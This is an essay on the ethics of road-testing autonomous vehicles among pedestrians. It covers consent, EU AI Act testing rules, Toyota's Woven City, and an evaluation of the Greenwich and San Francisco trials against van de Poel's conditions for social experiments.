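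Recording her is a separate question, because it can mean using her without endangering her. The social policy scholar Paul Spicker, whom Mollen cites, argues that researchers do not need consent to study what people do in public, but must still respect their rights and have safeguards in place. That seems right for a few seconds of footage of somebody crossing the road. Privacy law already governs that footage, and traffic engineers have counted and filmed pedestrians for decades without treating them as subjects.

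Walen would count the woman in Leeds as a subject if the trial sets out to learn from pedestrians, and otherwise as a bystander. If a company ran the trial in an American city at its own expense, the federal rules would not protect her in either case. Mollen would give her the same protection whether a company or a university owned the car. His thesis describes people who happen to be near such tests as possible "unknowing research subjects". Ibo van de Poel, another Delft philosopher, goes further and regards the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society.

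### Do the European Union's testing rules cover road vehicles?

Mollen takes the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as a possible model. Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, provided that the subjects have given informed consent and other conditions are met (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60*). Under Article 61, the company must first clearly explain to them the nature and objectives of the test and any inconvenience it may cause (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*). They can refuse, or leave later without giving a reason.

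Article 60 also limits a test to six months, with one possible extension of six more, and requires extra protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. It leaves in place any ethical review that national law requires but does not create a new one. The Act's exemption for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), so a company cannot avoid these rules by calling its trial research.

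Road vehicles fall outside the rules for a different reason. Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, and Section B is mainly about transport, including motor vehicles. In its original form, Article 60 covered only the uses of AI listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and very little of the Act applied to Section B products. So the rules that Mollen proposed as a model did not apply to autonomous vehicles, the first example in his article.

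The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to extend Article 60 to the products in Section A, but not to those in Section B. Articles 60 and 61 therefore still do not apply directly to road vehicles. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026).

However, the amendment also added Article 60a, which allows member states to permit real-world tests of Section B products. A state that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission before using it. The company has to agree a testing plan with the national authority, and the framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including informed consent. It does not have to include the condition that the company can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because some outcomes,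 such as a collision, cannot be reversed.

It is uncertain how much this will change road trials. Article 60a covers tests of whether a product meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the vehicle laws had not yet incorporated those requirements when the amendment passed. European countries were already holding road trials under their own laws, as Germany did with the minibuses in Hamburg. A company might argue that it is developing a service, not checking its compliance with the Act, and that its trial can continue under national traffic law without a new framework. The amendment does not clearly rule this out.

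The consent requirement also depends on who counts as a subject. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 61*). A passenger in an autonomous minibus clearly participates, but in everyday language somebody crossing the road in front of it does not.

The Act's exception for law enforcement lets the police test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but it still calls the people they test it on "subjects". A person can therefore be a subject without having agreed to take part, or perhaps without knowing about the test, which suggests that pedestrians could be subjects too. Legislators wrote no similar exception for vehicles. If pedestrians were subjects, a company using an Article 60a framework would need informed consent from everybody who might walk past, and no authority could approve a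 trial on an ordinary street. Article 60a is meant to make such tests possible, so authorities will probably interpret "subject" narrowly. Companies would then need consent from passengers, who could have declined to get in anyway, but not from people crossing in front of the minibus.

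## Can bystanders consent, and what could take the place of consent?

People on an ordinary street cannot individually consent to a trial, because the company does not know who they are and they can refuse only by staying off the street. Notices, changes of route, council votes and public consultation can each serve some of the purposes of consent, but none lets every person refuse.

### Three rules from medical research

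Millar and Heppner (2023), an engineering ethicist and a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Ottawa, make the strongest demand. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, they want developers of safety-critical technology to follow three rules that medical researchers already follow. They call a technology "safety-critical" if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its intended purpose, a definition that covers self-driving cars as well as new drugs. They point out that even at the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody thought it acceptable to release a vaccine widely first and test its safety afterwards.

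Under the rule on informed consent, a developer should tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks, and give them a real chance to opt out. The rule on existing safeguards comes from the medical principle that researchers may not normally withhold the best proven treatment, known as the standard of care, to test a new one. The rule on reporting follows drug companies' duty to report serious adverse reactions. Millar and Heppner suggest that an industry standard could halt testing once harms pass an agreed threshold.

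Millar and Heppner apply the rule on safeguards to the Tempe crash. They argue that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was the standard of care for anyone on Mill Avenue, and that Uber withheld it by switching it off. The comparison fits because Uber gave pedestrians less protection than an ordinary Volvo would have. A developer might object that two braking systems can interfere with each other, as Uber's and Volvo's did. But the medical guidelines that Millar and Heppner cite allow researchers to replace an established treatment when the evidence suggests the new one is at least as good. Under the same exception, Uber could have relied on its own braking once track tests showed that it protected pedestrians at least as well as Volvo's.

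A developer can follow the rules on safeguards and reporting without knowing who is on the road, but to follow the rule on consent it has to find each person and ask. Millar and Heppner illustrate consent with Facebook's experiment on its users' moods, where the company had an account for every subject and could have asked them on screen. They do not explain how Uber could have asked Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by one of its test cars.

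Millar and Heppner also describe Tesla, which for years labelled its driver-assistance software "beta", the industry's word for a nearly finished product that still needs testing by large numbers of users. They doubt that many owners understand their part in the test. Still, an owner who switches the software on has at least had the chance to read the label, while a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to take part.

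### Why consent fails on a street

Mollen and his supervisor, Michael Klenk, wrote a chapter of Mollen's thesis about how a trial changes people's choices. Before the trial, a woman in Leeds can decide whether to walk down her street and, separately, whether to volunteer for an experiment with self-driving cars. Once the company brings in the cars, she can no longer use the street without being part of the test. Mollen and Klenk call this joining of two previously independent options "coupling".

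A sign at the end of the road would tell a bystander about the test and let her weigh it up, but she would still have to accept the test or stop using the street. Even if she agreed, the sign would not have given her back a free choice.

Mollen and Klenk argue that how serious coupling is depends on how important the place is to a person, how bad the experiment is, and how much control she has over the arrangement. One of their cases is a Dutch street of bars where police tested technology to predict violence. Most people could spend an evening somewhere else, but could not so easily avoid a street where they live, work or vote. By that measure, residential streets are among the worst places to hold a trial, although testing a few cars with attentive safety drivers is among the milder experiments.

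A company that wanted to ask everybody for consent would also have to identify them, which Mollen calls the identification problem. Uber could not have asked Herzberg, because it could not have known in advance that she would cross Mill Avenue that night. A company also needs to know who its subjects are to let them withdraw, compensate those it harms, tell them afterwards what it did, or give extra protection to vulnerable people. Facebook knows which accounts it experiments on, and Amazon knows who works in the warehouse where it tests a robot, but a company testing cars on a public street doesn't know who will walk down it.

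Some researchers think this is too lenient on experimenters. Mollen quotes the political scientists McDermott and Hatemi on large field experiments: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." They mention radio, billboards and phone alerts, which governments already use to announce road closures and child abductions. Such alerts would tell people in Leeds about five test cars, but they would not collect answers. The proposal suits experiments by post or online, where the researcher has a list of recipients who can reply.

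#### Asking everyone on one street

Suppose the Leeds cars use a street of 60 homes for six months. The numbers in this table are invented but plausible for a street near a school or a row of shops.

| Who | How many | Could the company ask them first? | What would refusing cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who live there | 120 | Yes, by knocking on doors | Moving house, since they cannot avoid their own street |
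| Children who live there | 30 | Only together with their parents | The same, and the decision would not be theirs |
| Visitors | 20 a day | Only those whom residents expect and can warn | Seeing friends or family somewhere else |
| Delivery workers, carers and builders | 25 a day | Some of them, through their employers | Pay, or possibly the job |
| People walking or cycling through | 200 a day | No | A longer way round |

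The adult residents are the easiest to ask, and even they would probably not all agree. If each of the 120 had a 95% chance of saying yes, independently of the others, the chance of everyone agreeing would be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 30%. Neighbours influence one another, so the calculation is rough, but 95% is generous, given that about a fifth of the neighbours in the Great Self-Driving Exploration expected autonomous vehicles to make local transport worse.

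A young child cannot weigh the risk. Parents can decide for a child at home, but the child may walk to a friend's house on another street that the cars use. Children are also among the pedestrians whose behaviour developers find hardest to predict and most want to study.

Delivery workers are the least free to refuse. A courier paid by the parcel loses money by skipping the street, and an employed courier may lose more. The company running the trial could ask the delivery firm instead, but the firm's agreement would not be the courier's, and some delivery firms hope to use self-driving vans themselves.

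The company would have no way to write to the people passing through. At 200 a day, they would make more than 36,000 trips down the street in six months. A rule that everybody must consent would therefore be a ban on street trials. Anyone who wants such a ban should argue for it openly, on the grounds of danger or fairness, instead of asking for a consent procedure that no company could complete.

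#### Leaving the experiment

Research subjects normally have the right to stop at any time without penalty. In *Moving out of the Human Vivarium*, Mollen (2023) asks what happens to that right when the laboratory is somebody's home. He imagines a participant, Petra, who lets researchers install a device in her house. If she changes her mind, they remove it and she is no worse off. In a second case, the researchers built the house and Petra moved in to test the device there, so she has to move out if she wants to withdraw.

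Moving house cost about £7,000 on average in Britain in 2020, according to a consumer organisation that Mollen cites. Researchers have also linked moving to poorer mental health, especially in children and adolescents. People with little money find it hardest to get another home. Mollen counts these burdens as a penalty even though nobody means to punish Petra, because withdrawing leaves her worse off than before she joined.

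He makes this argument about purpose-built houses, and a public street is different. In Leeds the company brings the cars to the residents, as the researchers brought the device to Petra's own house, so a resident who objects could fairly say that the cars should leave. But removing the cars would end the trial for the other 59 households too, including any that liked it, whereas the researchers could remove Petra's device without affecting anyone else. If the cars stay, the objector has to put up with them or pay to move.

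### A town whose residents sign up

People agree to experiments before they arrive at Woven City, a town Toyota built on the site of one of its old factories near Mount Fuji. Companies test new products among the residents there, and the projects include automated driving. Toyota (2026) reported 100 residents in 50 households in April and expects about 300 eventually.

In August 2026 Toyota invited applications from about 25 more households for a two-year stay beginning in March 2027. Every member of the household must agree to share data about their life there and to the use of their image in the media. Residents aged 16 or 17 must consent together with a parent or guardian. For younger children, the parent or guardian decides alone. Applicants must also accept that they will live in "a city as a test course" and follow its safety rules. Toyota then invites residents to choose how much they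 take part in developing the products.

This is much closer to consent in medicine than anything a company could arrange in Leeds. The company knows who its residents are, so it can explain the experiments to them and turn away anyone who does not agree. Mollen and Klenk's complaint about coupling hardly applies, because nobody lived on those streets before they became a test course. Applicants must sign the lease before they can visit the homes, which leaves them less informed than they could be, but they know they are joining an experiment.

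Their consent may become less free once they have moved in. Toyota allows applicants to withdraw before the contract, though they may lose their deposit. Its guidelines set no terms for a household that later wants to stop taking part in the experiments but keep its home. By then the family will have given up its previous home, and the children may have changed schools, so the family will be in Petra's position. If only one partner wants to leave, the couple must move together or separate. A girl whose parents agreed for her at 15 might object at 16. Toyota requires a resident's own consent at that age, but the guidelines do not mention asking her again.

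Some of Woven City's first residents had another reason to find it hard to refuse. Toyota employees and their families were among those who moved in when it opened in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Futuristic Experimental City" Toyota Woven City Officially Launched*. Many were probably keen to go, but people have more to lose by complaining about a town if their employer runs it.

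Residents have more control over their personal data than over vehicle tests on their street. Under its privacy notice, Toyota needs a resident's consent to use personal data for anything beyond the stated purposes, though these already include research and product development. Residents may ask the company to stop using their data or to delete it, but neither request would keep test vehicles off their street.

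Mollen suggests two remedies for live-in laboratories. The experimenters could promise comparable housing to anyone who withdraws and pay for the move, or they could invite people only for short stays, so that participants still had a home to return to. Toyota could adopt the first fairly easily. In Leeds, an offer of rehousing would do little for people who wanted to stay on their street without the cars.

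### What could stand in for consent?

In medical research, consent informs people, lets them refuse, and makes researchers accountable to someone else. A substitute for consent in street trials may do one of these things well and the others badly.

#### Notices and marked vehicles

Notices inform people only if they read them. *Designing for Civic Trust* (2026), a set of conference slides, collects residents' reactions to labels and an online portal meant to explain how a city gathers data in public places. "I'm not going to take the time to scan that QR code," one person said. Another wanted to get on a bike and had no time to read. One tester asked for an opt-out like the one airports offer for facial recognition. These are a few selected comments about data collection, not vehicles, but a person crossing the road in front of a car has even less time to read a notice than someone getting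 on a bike.

A clear marking on the vehicle, such as the words "Autonomous Shuttle" on a purple minibus in Punggol, lets people give it more room even if they know nothing else about the trial. A letter sent to the 60 homes in Leeds well before the cars arrive would do more, because residents could object while the company was still choosing its route. The letter would not reach people passing through, however, and a painted label doesn't help blind pedestrians. None of these measures lets anyone refuse, though they do help people who can take another route.

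#### Keeping off a street on request

If the company agrees to keep its cars off a street, people can again use that street without taking part in the trial. Mollen and Klenk point out that a public square is the same for everybody, unlike a website, which can show each visitor a different version. But a company can treat streets differently, and it already limits its cars to areas it has mapped.

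It is hard to decide whose request to opt out should count. On a street of 60 households, one household could decide for the other 59, but if a majority has to agree, some objectors will still have the trial on their street. Under either rule, when a street opts out, testing moves to other streets. If 10 of 50 streets opt out and the fleet drives as far as before, the other 40 get 25% more test traffic on average. Those 40 would probably include the streets where people had less time, less English or less practice in writing to companies. To avoid adding traffic there, the company would have to drive fewer miles.

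Exclusions make most sense for places that people cannot avoid, such as the only road to a school or a clinic. A company could also agree, without a vote, to a request for an exclusion from someone with a particular need, such as a blind resident who walks with a guide dog. Someone outside the company would need to check that the cars stayed away, which Los Angeles could not do with Waymo.

#### Approval by an elected body

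Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, accept that a company cannot ask everyone on the street for permission, and argue that approval by public authorities can serve as the community's consent. This would be a strange idea in medicine, where a city council cannot enrol a healthy adult in a drug trial, but it is much more familiar on the roads. Councils decide on speed limits, bus lanes and lorry routes without asking each person, even though these decisions change the dangers people face.

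An elected body does most for residents when it can stop a trial. Mollen and Klenk cite the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm, who use the testing of self-driving cars in a neighbourhood as an example of "dominating" risk, in which one party has unchecked power to impose a risk on another. They consider this wrong even if nobody gets hurt. On this view, a council that can end the trial gives residents a protection that no survey could, even one that found every resident content.

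American and British councils mostly lack the power to veto trials with safety drivers, so approval by an elected local body remains largely a proposal. A state legislature is also elected, but it decides for every street in the state at once and is unlikely to reconsider because of trouble on one of them. Even a council with a veto would be an imperfect stand-in for bystanders' consent, because it may want the company's investment and because a courier who lives in the next town cannot vote there.

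#### Consultation, as in emergency medicine

Emergency doctors also need to study people they cannot ask for consent. A paramedic testing a new device on an unconscious patient has no time to find a relative and explain the study. American rules allow such research without assuming that everybody would agree to it. As Goedicke and colleagues explain, an ethics committee judges each study separately and can approve it without the patients' consent if the researchers take other steps. They must consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come. Afterwards they must publish enough information for the community to learn about the study and its results.

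Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by public authorities provides much of the same protection for street trials. The comparison with research on unconscious patients is useful, but most pedestrians can answer a question. They are hard to ask because there are too many of them and nobody knows their names. That is a good reason not to ask the 200 people who pass through each day, but it doesn't excuse a company from asking the 120 adults who live there. The company should also consult the residents' representatives.

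An emergency patient also has more to gain than a bystander. Under the American rules, an emergency study must offer its subjects the prospect of a direct benefit, and they need treatment in any case. A woman crossing in front of a test car gains nothing. But her risk from a small trial is far lower than that of someone close to death who receives an experimental treatment, so it needs less justification.

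Emergency researchers also have to satisfy an independent committee, whereas the company in Leeds would answer only to itself. Goedicke and colleagues' case for public approval is therefore convincing only where an authority examines the trial, as in Singapore, rather than simply letting companies in, as Arizona did. Even the American committees that review emergency research only have to consult the community, and they may approve a study that some of its members object to.

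#### What would a community need to know?

Whoever decides for a community needs to know how the cars are behaving, and the company has most of that information. Goedicke and colleagues put the point simply: if public authorities are to give informed consent for a community, "they must be properly informed". They call data sharing an imperfect proxy for consent and propose that the amount a company discloses should depend on what happened:

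- In normal driving, the company would share enough, almost as it happens, to show how its cars behave around other road users.
- When a safety driver takes over, the company would describe the circumstances in enough detail for other developers to recreate them and test their own software.
- After a collision, it would share as much as possible, so that investigators could reconstruct the crash and its causes.

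Reports of takeovers and collisions would be due within one or two weeks, in a standard machine-readable format. A neutral third party would hold the data and decide who could see what, as the non-profit MITRE does for American aviation.

Goedicke and colleagues also want companies to share more data about near-crashes, which is probably the most useful part of the proposal for a neighbourhood. A council reviewing five cars after six months would probably have no serious crash to examine. It would learn much more from an account of a near miss like the one in Punggol, including the pedestrians' positions and the car's prediction, than from a crash count of zero.

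Existing reports often fall short of this. Many of Waymo's descriptions of takeovers in California referred only to an "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". Sweden gave companies a year to report an incident, so a six-month trial would be over before any report was due.

Sharing would also reduce the danger. If one developer finds that its cars misread a certain kind of junction, the others can learn this without putting more pedestrians at risk. Goedicke and colleagues add an argument from fairness. People near the cars bear the risk of a trial while companies get most of the immediate benefit, so sharing what the companies learn returns some of the benefit early. They admit that this takes away some competitive advantage. They don't mention that much of the benefit would go to rival developers and to road users in other cities, rather than to people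 on the street where the cars drove.

Data alone would not inform residents. Few people could interpret a file of lidar readings, so somebody would have to turn it into a plain account of what happened on which road. The data also arrive too late for the first decision, which has to rely on simulation, track tests and trials in other places. If the public treats every takeover as a failure, a company may discourage its safety drivers from taking over, making the trial more dangerous. An authority should ask why drivers took over, but it should not punish a company merely because they did so often. It must also be able to check the company's account, which may leave out the worst part of a crash, as Cruise's did.

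### Nobody consents to human drivers either

Defenders of trials can reply that residents never agreed to share the road with human drivers, who kill thousands of pedestrians a year in the United States. A 17-year-old can take a first driving lesson on a residential street without the neighbours' consent, and it is not obvious why a test car should need it.

Coupling does not answer this, because walking down a street already means accepting its traffic. Mollen and Klenk consider a similar objection about toll roads, which drivers cannot use without paying. They reply that drivers know about the toll and that a road built as a toll road never offered free passage. But they concede that if an authority started charging for a free road, it would raise the same kind of ethical question as a trial.

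By that reasoning, ordinary traffic is different because it was there when most residents moved in, while the test cars arrived later. That is true, but a new bus route or supermarket can also bring heavy vehicles to a quiet street, and nobody thinks each resident must consent. Coupling describes what residents lose when a trial arrives. Whether that loss is serious enough to require their agreement depends on the danger, the benefit and who controls them. Learner drivers are a fair comparison on all of these.

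A learner driver in Britain needs a provisional licence, L-plates and a qualified driver in the next seat, and must pass an examiner's test before driving alone. Ordinary British trials of autonomous vehicles are also supervised, but only the driverless pilots have anything like an examiner. Supervision may also work better with learners than with autonomous vehicles, because a parent beside a nervous teenager expects mistakes and is less likely to stop paying attention.

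The risk from learners is also familiar. Insurers and governments have decades of records on new drivers, which legislators can use to adjust the rules, but nobody has such records for a new driving system. Learners also make mistakes individually and do not drive very far. If a learner covers 1,000 miles before the test, the five Leeds cars would together drive that distance in two days, and any software fault would affect all five.

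Mutual benefit is harder to compare. Most drivers were once learners, but young children and blind adults have never learned to drive. They still benefit because the buses, ambulances and delivery vans they rely on need trained drivers. A trial could offer something similar, and a blind resident might gain far more from a working driverless taxi than from another human motorist. But that gain is uncertain and may reach another city first, while the company starts to gain from its test data at once.

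The objection is a good answer to the demand that every bystander must agree, which nobody makes of other traffic, but it does not show that a company needs nobody's permission. Learners drive under rules that an elected legislature made, and the authorities can take away a bad driver's licence. A company that asks to be treated like a learner should accept an outside test and the possibility of losing its permission to use the road.

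If a system has driven many millions of miles on similar streets with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, neighbours who accept learner drivers have little reason to demand special consent on safety grounds. They may still object to the cameras, the noise or the profits. A prototype with no record deserves closer scrutiny than a learner gets. So may a system with a good record after a major update, because new software might change how the car drives overnight, which does not happen with a newly licensed teenager.

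## What conditions should a trial meet?

Organisers who cannot get everyone's consent still need a way to judge whether a trial is acceptable. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, lists sixteen conditions for introducing a new technology into society. He regards any such introduction as a social experiment because even careful developers cannot predict every effect.

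In his sense, a technology is experimental while people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits, so building another bridge to a known design is not an experiment. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody has yet stored the waste for the 10,000 years it needs. Waymo's cars are likewise far less experimental on the streets of Phoenix than around road works on a freeway.

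Van de Poel starts from a dilemma about controlling technology that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it.

### Why consent is not enough

In 1983, Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, compared engineering to a social experiment and wanted the people affected to give informed consent. Besides the familiar problems of identifying these people and giving each of them a veto, van de Poel has two objections about the risks themselves.

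Residents on a test route face a collective risk that none of them can refuse alone, like the neighbours of a chemical plant who share the danger of an explosion. By contrast, a person can decide for herself whether to use a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, and any harm falls mostly on her.

The information residents need to give informed consent may also not exist. A company with a new driving system cannot tell them how often it would kill someone, so even a resident who read every document would be agreeing to an unknown risk.

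Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people who can't be identified. Van de Poel notes that if the group had to be unanimous, a single member could still block the experiment. If a majority could decide, the approval might be legitimate, but the outvoted members would not have consented. He accepts collective approval without calling it consent, and adds other protections for people who lose the vote.

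### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel built his list from three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to the Nazi experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki, which covers medical research; and the American Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics, then adapted the rules that assume a scientist with a known set of subjects.

Seven conditions are about avoiding harm. Organisers should first use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. Once the technology is in public, they should monitor its effects without invading people's privacy, keep the risks as low as they reasonably can, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should expand it in deliberate steps, so that mistakes stay small. They should also avoid locking society into the technology or weakening society's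 ability to cope with surprises.

Two conditions are about doing good. It must be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and organisers must clearly divide responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. Van de Poel deliberately does not ask them to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, as a medical committee would, because nobody can quantify either for a new technology.

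Four conditions protect autonomy. The people affected should be informed and should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and a body with democratic legitimacy should approve it. The last three conditions are about justice. Organisers should leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure that they in particular benefit. Organisers should also share hazards and benefits fairly, and compensate people for irreversible harm. Without these protections, a majority could approve an experiment and leave a minority to carry all the risk.

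The reasonable alternatives to a street trial change as tools improve. Engineers can feed recordings from real roads into a simulator, but Humnabadkar and colleagues write that a system that does well in a virtual city may still struggle with odd lighting, sudden weather or unusual behaviour on a real street. As that gap narrows, companies will find it harder to justify learning among pedestrians what they could learn in a simulator.

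Van de Poel treats each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. He offers the list as a framework for argument and warns against using it as a checklist, so a trial that falls short on one condition does not automatically fail.

### GATEway and San Francisco compared

The table applies the conditions to two very different trials. GATEway's public pod service ran in Greenwich for four weeks in March 2018. Cruise and Waymo ran driverless services in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, until the state suspended Cruise's permits.

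Most of the evidence on Greenwich comes from *Trial 1* (Fernández-Medina, Delmonte and colleagues, 2018) and the project's closing summary, TRL's *This is Just the Beginning*. TRL led the project, so it was judging its own work. For San Francisco, the main documents are the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's expansion, and SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), in which the city's transport and planning agencies asked the commission to reconsider its approval of Waymo. The agencies were arguing their own case, so their account isn't neutral either. Another reader could reasonably grade several of the verdicts one step higher or lower.

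| Condition | GATEway pods, Greenwich | Driverless services, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding harm** | | |
| No other reasonable way to learn | Met. Several days of vehicle tests came first, and a driving simulator answered some questions about motorists. | Partly met. Tests with safety drivers came first, but cars still drove over fire hoses, which a company could lay out on a track. |
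| Monitoring, with privacy protected | Met. Staff watched the pods, university researchers observed people on the path, and an ethics panel considered data protection. | Partly met. Companies sent data to the commission but did not have to report unplanned stops. Residents objected to the cameras. |
| Able and willing to change or stop | Met. Staff reviewed each day's events and updated the safety case. No major incident tested their willingness to stop. | Partly met. The state suspended Cruise's permits, three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian. |
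| Risks as low as reasonable | Met. The pods were very slow, with a steward in each and a marshal at every stop. Some still scraped bollards or signposts. | Partly met. Cruise's cars were limited to 35 miles an hour, but the commission set no conditions on blocking emergency crews. |
| Growth in deliberate steps | Met. A prototype ran in 2017 and four pods in 2018. | Partly met. Cruise's paid driverless rides began at night in part of the city. The commission then lifted the limits on area and hours together. |
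| No lock-in | Met. The public service ended after four weeks. | Unknown. The state could withdraw permits, but it is too early to say how far streets and habits will adapt to the cars. |
| No weakening of the ability to cope | Met. Four slow pods on a riverside path were unlikely to hold up emergency services. | Unmet. Fire crews had filed 55 reports of interference by August 2023. |
| **Doing good** | | |
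| Benefit reasonable to expect | Met. Such a service could help people who cannot walk far, although 41% of surveyed riders expected no effect on their own mobility. | Met. Blind people's organisations were among the 39 supporters of Cruise's application. |
| Clear responsibilities | Met. One trial manager was the contact for emergencies, and each partner had a defined job. | Partly met. Cruise said the DMV was responsible for how the cars drove and the city for traffic offences. The city said it lacked the means to enforce the traffic code. |
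| **Respecting autonomy** | | |
| People informed | Partly met. Marshals gave information to passers-by, but only at the four stops. | Partly met. The public could read collision reports but saw operating data only with parts blacked out. |
| Democratic approval | Partly met. The borough council was a partner in the project, not an outside judge of it. | Partly met. A state commission approved the services over the objections of city agencies. |
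| Influence over the trial | Partly met. Residents could comment but had no vote on the route. | Partly met. Opponents spoke at length, but the commission adopted none of the limits that the city wanted. |
| Freedom to withdraw | Partly met. Riders could get off, but walkers had to share the path or avoid it. | Unmet. The cars could drive anywhere in the city at any hour. |
| **Justice** | | |
| Vulnerable people protected or benefiting | Partly met. Every stop had a wheelchair ramp, but only 4 of 118 surveyed riders reported a disability or additional travel need. | Partly met. Blind riders stood to gain, but no rule required cars that could carry a wheelchair. |
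| Fair share of risk and benefit | Partly met. The risk was small, but only 3% of surveyed riders lived in the area. | Unknown. Nobody seems to have published miles or rides by neighbourhood income. |
| Harm reversible or compensated | Met. An insurer covered the pods. | Partly met. Companies had to be able to pay for injuries, but delayed bus passengers had no compensation. |

GATEway met every condition on harm but fully met none of the four on autonomy, so even a careful trial can leave the people around it with little say. It achieved its safety with a level of staffing that a large trial could not afford. At least ten staff worked each trial day to run up to four pods, which could carry twelve passengers in total. The pods covered 2,299 miles without a major incident. By the formula for crash-free miles, this rules out only rates higher than about one major incident every 770 miles.

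TRL also submitted the trial to an ethics panel, though British law did not require it. The panel asked whether the pods' machine-learning software might pick up new behaviour during the trial, so that the earlier tests no longer applied. The software's developer replied that the pods would not learn anything outside the limits the team had already tested. The question shows why such panels are useful. But the panel belonged to TRL, and its chair was the company's Academy Director. The holder of that post introduced the project's enthusiastic closing summary.

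San Francisco's process was more open, but the city had less effect on the result. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the commission heard six and a half hours of public comment before the vote. Opposition had already led it to postpone two votes, in June and July, TTNews reported. But the commission's rules don't allow protests based purely on policy objections. Its staff therefore reclassified the city's protest against Cruise as a "response", although it described 92 unplanned stops reported through emergency calls in seven months. The city was also divided, as Mayor London Breed welcomed the approval, according to *Driverless taxis get the green light in San Francisco* (Carey, 2023).

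The famous vote also came late. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares for Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) explains that both companies could already give free driverless rides across the city at all hours, and that the vote let them charge. Fares mattered because they could pay for larger fleets. Early in 2023 Cruise had 30 driverless cars on the streets at night, and by August it had about 300, according to the California Globe, a small regional outlet. To make growth happen in deliberate steps, a regulator would have needed to set those steps before the free rides began, when far fewer people were paying attention.

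The 55 reports from fire crews don't match the 31 that the fire department gave a television station in 2026. The later figure probably covers a different period or set of companies.

### Who was exposed, and who could ride?

Developers tend to choose places that suit their cars. In the podcast episode *How could self-driving cars change the world?*, Stilgoe describes Phoenix as a laboratory with car-friendly streets and a sunny climate. Some developers hope to master one area before moving to the next, a strategy Tennant and Stilgoe describe with the phrase "solve the world one place at a time". In early 2021, Waymo's driverless cars served a small group of users across about 50 square miles around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Under this strategy, districts with narrow streets, heavy foot traffic or bad weather wait longest for any benefit.

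States compete for trials too. In 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing, and when Uber left San Francisco the following year because it lacked a permit, he publicly welcomed the company. He wanted investment and jobs. Those gains would be spread thinly across Arizona, while the risk fell on people along the test routes, such as Elaine Herzberg. An elected government may accept some risk for the sake of growth, but the light rules attracted Uber, so Arizona was competing partly by offering its residents less protection.

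Greenwich was chosen mostly for the project's needs, and partly for passengers'.

TRL picked the Thames Path because walkers, cyclists, tourists and commuters all used it, it linked the river boats and the Underground to new housing, and a hotel on the route could store and charge the pods. Of the riders TRL surveyed, 39% had come to the area only to take part and 19% were tourists. About a quarter had a professional interest in driverless vehicles. The people who walked the path every day met the pods most often, but hardly any of them were among the surveyed riders.

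Another GATEway trial had more overlap between the people exposed to the vehicle and the people who benefited from it. The online grocer Ocado delivered shopping by autonomous van on a housing development in the same borough, so some of the households the van passed also received groceries from it. However, customers had to walk out to the van and carry their bags home, which suits disabled customers least.

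Columbus, Ohio, tried to base its trial on local need. In February 2020 the city launched a small autonomous shuttle in Linden, a low-income and mainly Black district, to connect housing with a community centre and a transit hub. About two weeks later a passenger fell from her seat when the shuttle braked suddenly, and NHTSA suspended passenger service on that make of shuttle nationwide. During the pandemic the Linden shuttle carried boxes of food instead of passengers.

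Van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people allows an experiment in a poor district if its residents in particular benefit. The Linden trial was meant to benefit residents in this way but barely did, because they got only two weeks of rides on an unproven vehicle. An ordinary minibus with a driver could have provided the same connection. If a city justifies a trial by a district's need for transport, it should commit to providing that transport even if the technology fails.

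#### Where the miles and the rides fall

To judge whether a trial is fair to the whole city, residents would need to know where the fleet drives and where it picks people up. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network (2023)* calls the effects of autonomous vehicles on fairness in transport unclear.

The nearest evidence concerns ride-hailing with human drivers, and it is mixed. *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions? (2022)* cites a study which found that Black riders were 73% more likely than white riders to have a taxi trip cancelled, and that ride-hailing almost eliminated the difference. But it also cites research that found lower pick-up rates in poorer parts of New York and longer waits at night in Seattle districts with more residents from racial minorities. In Atlanta, estimated waiting times had no significant link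 to race or income.

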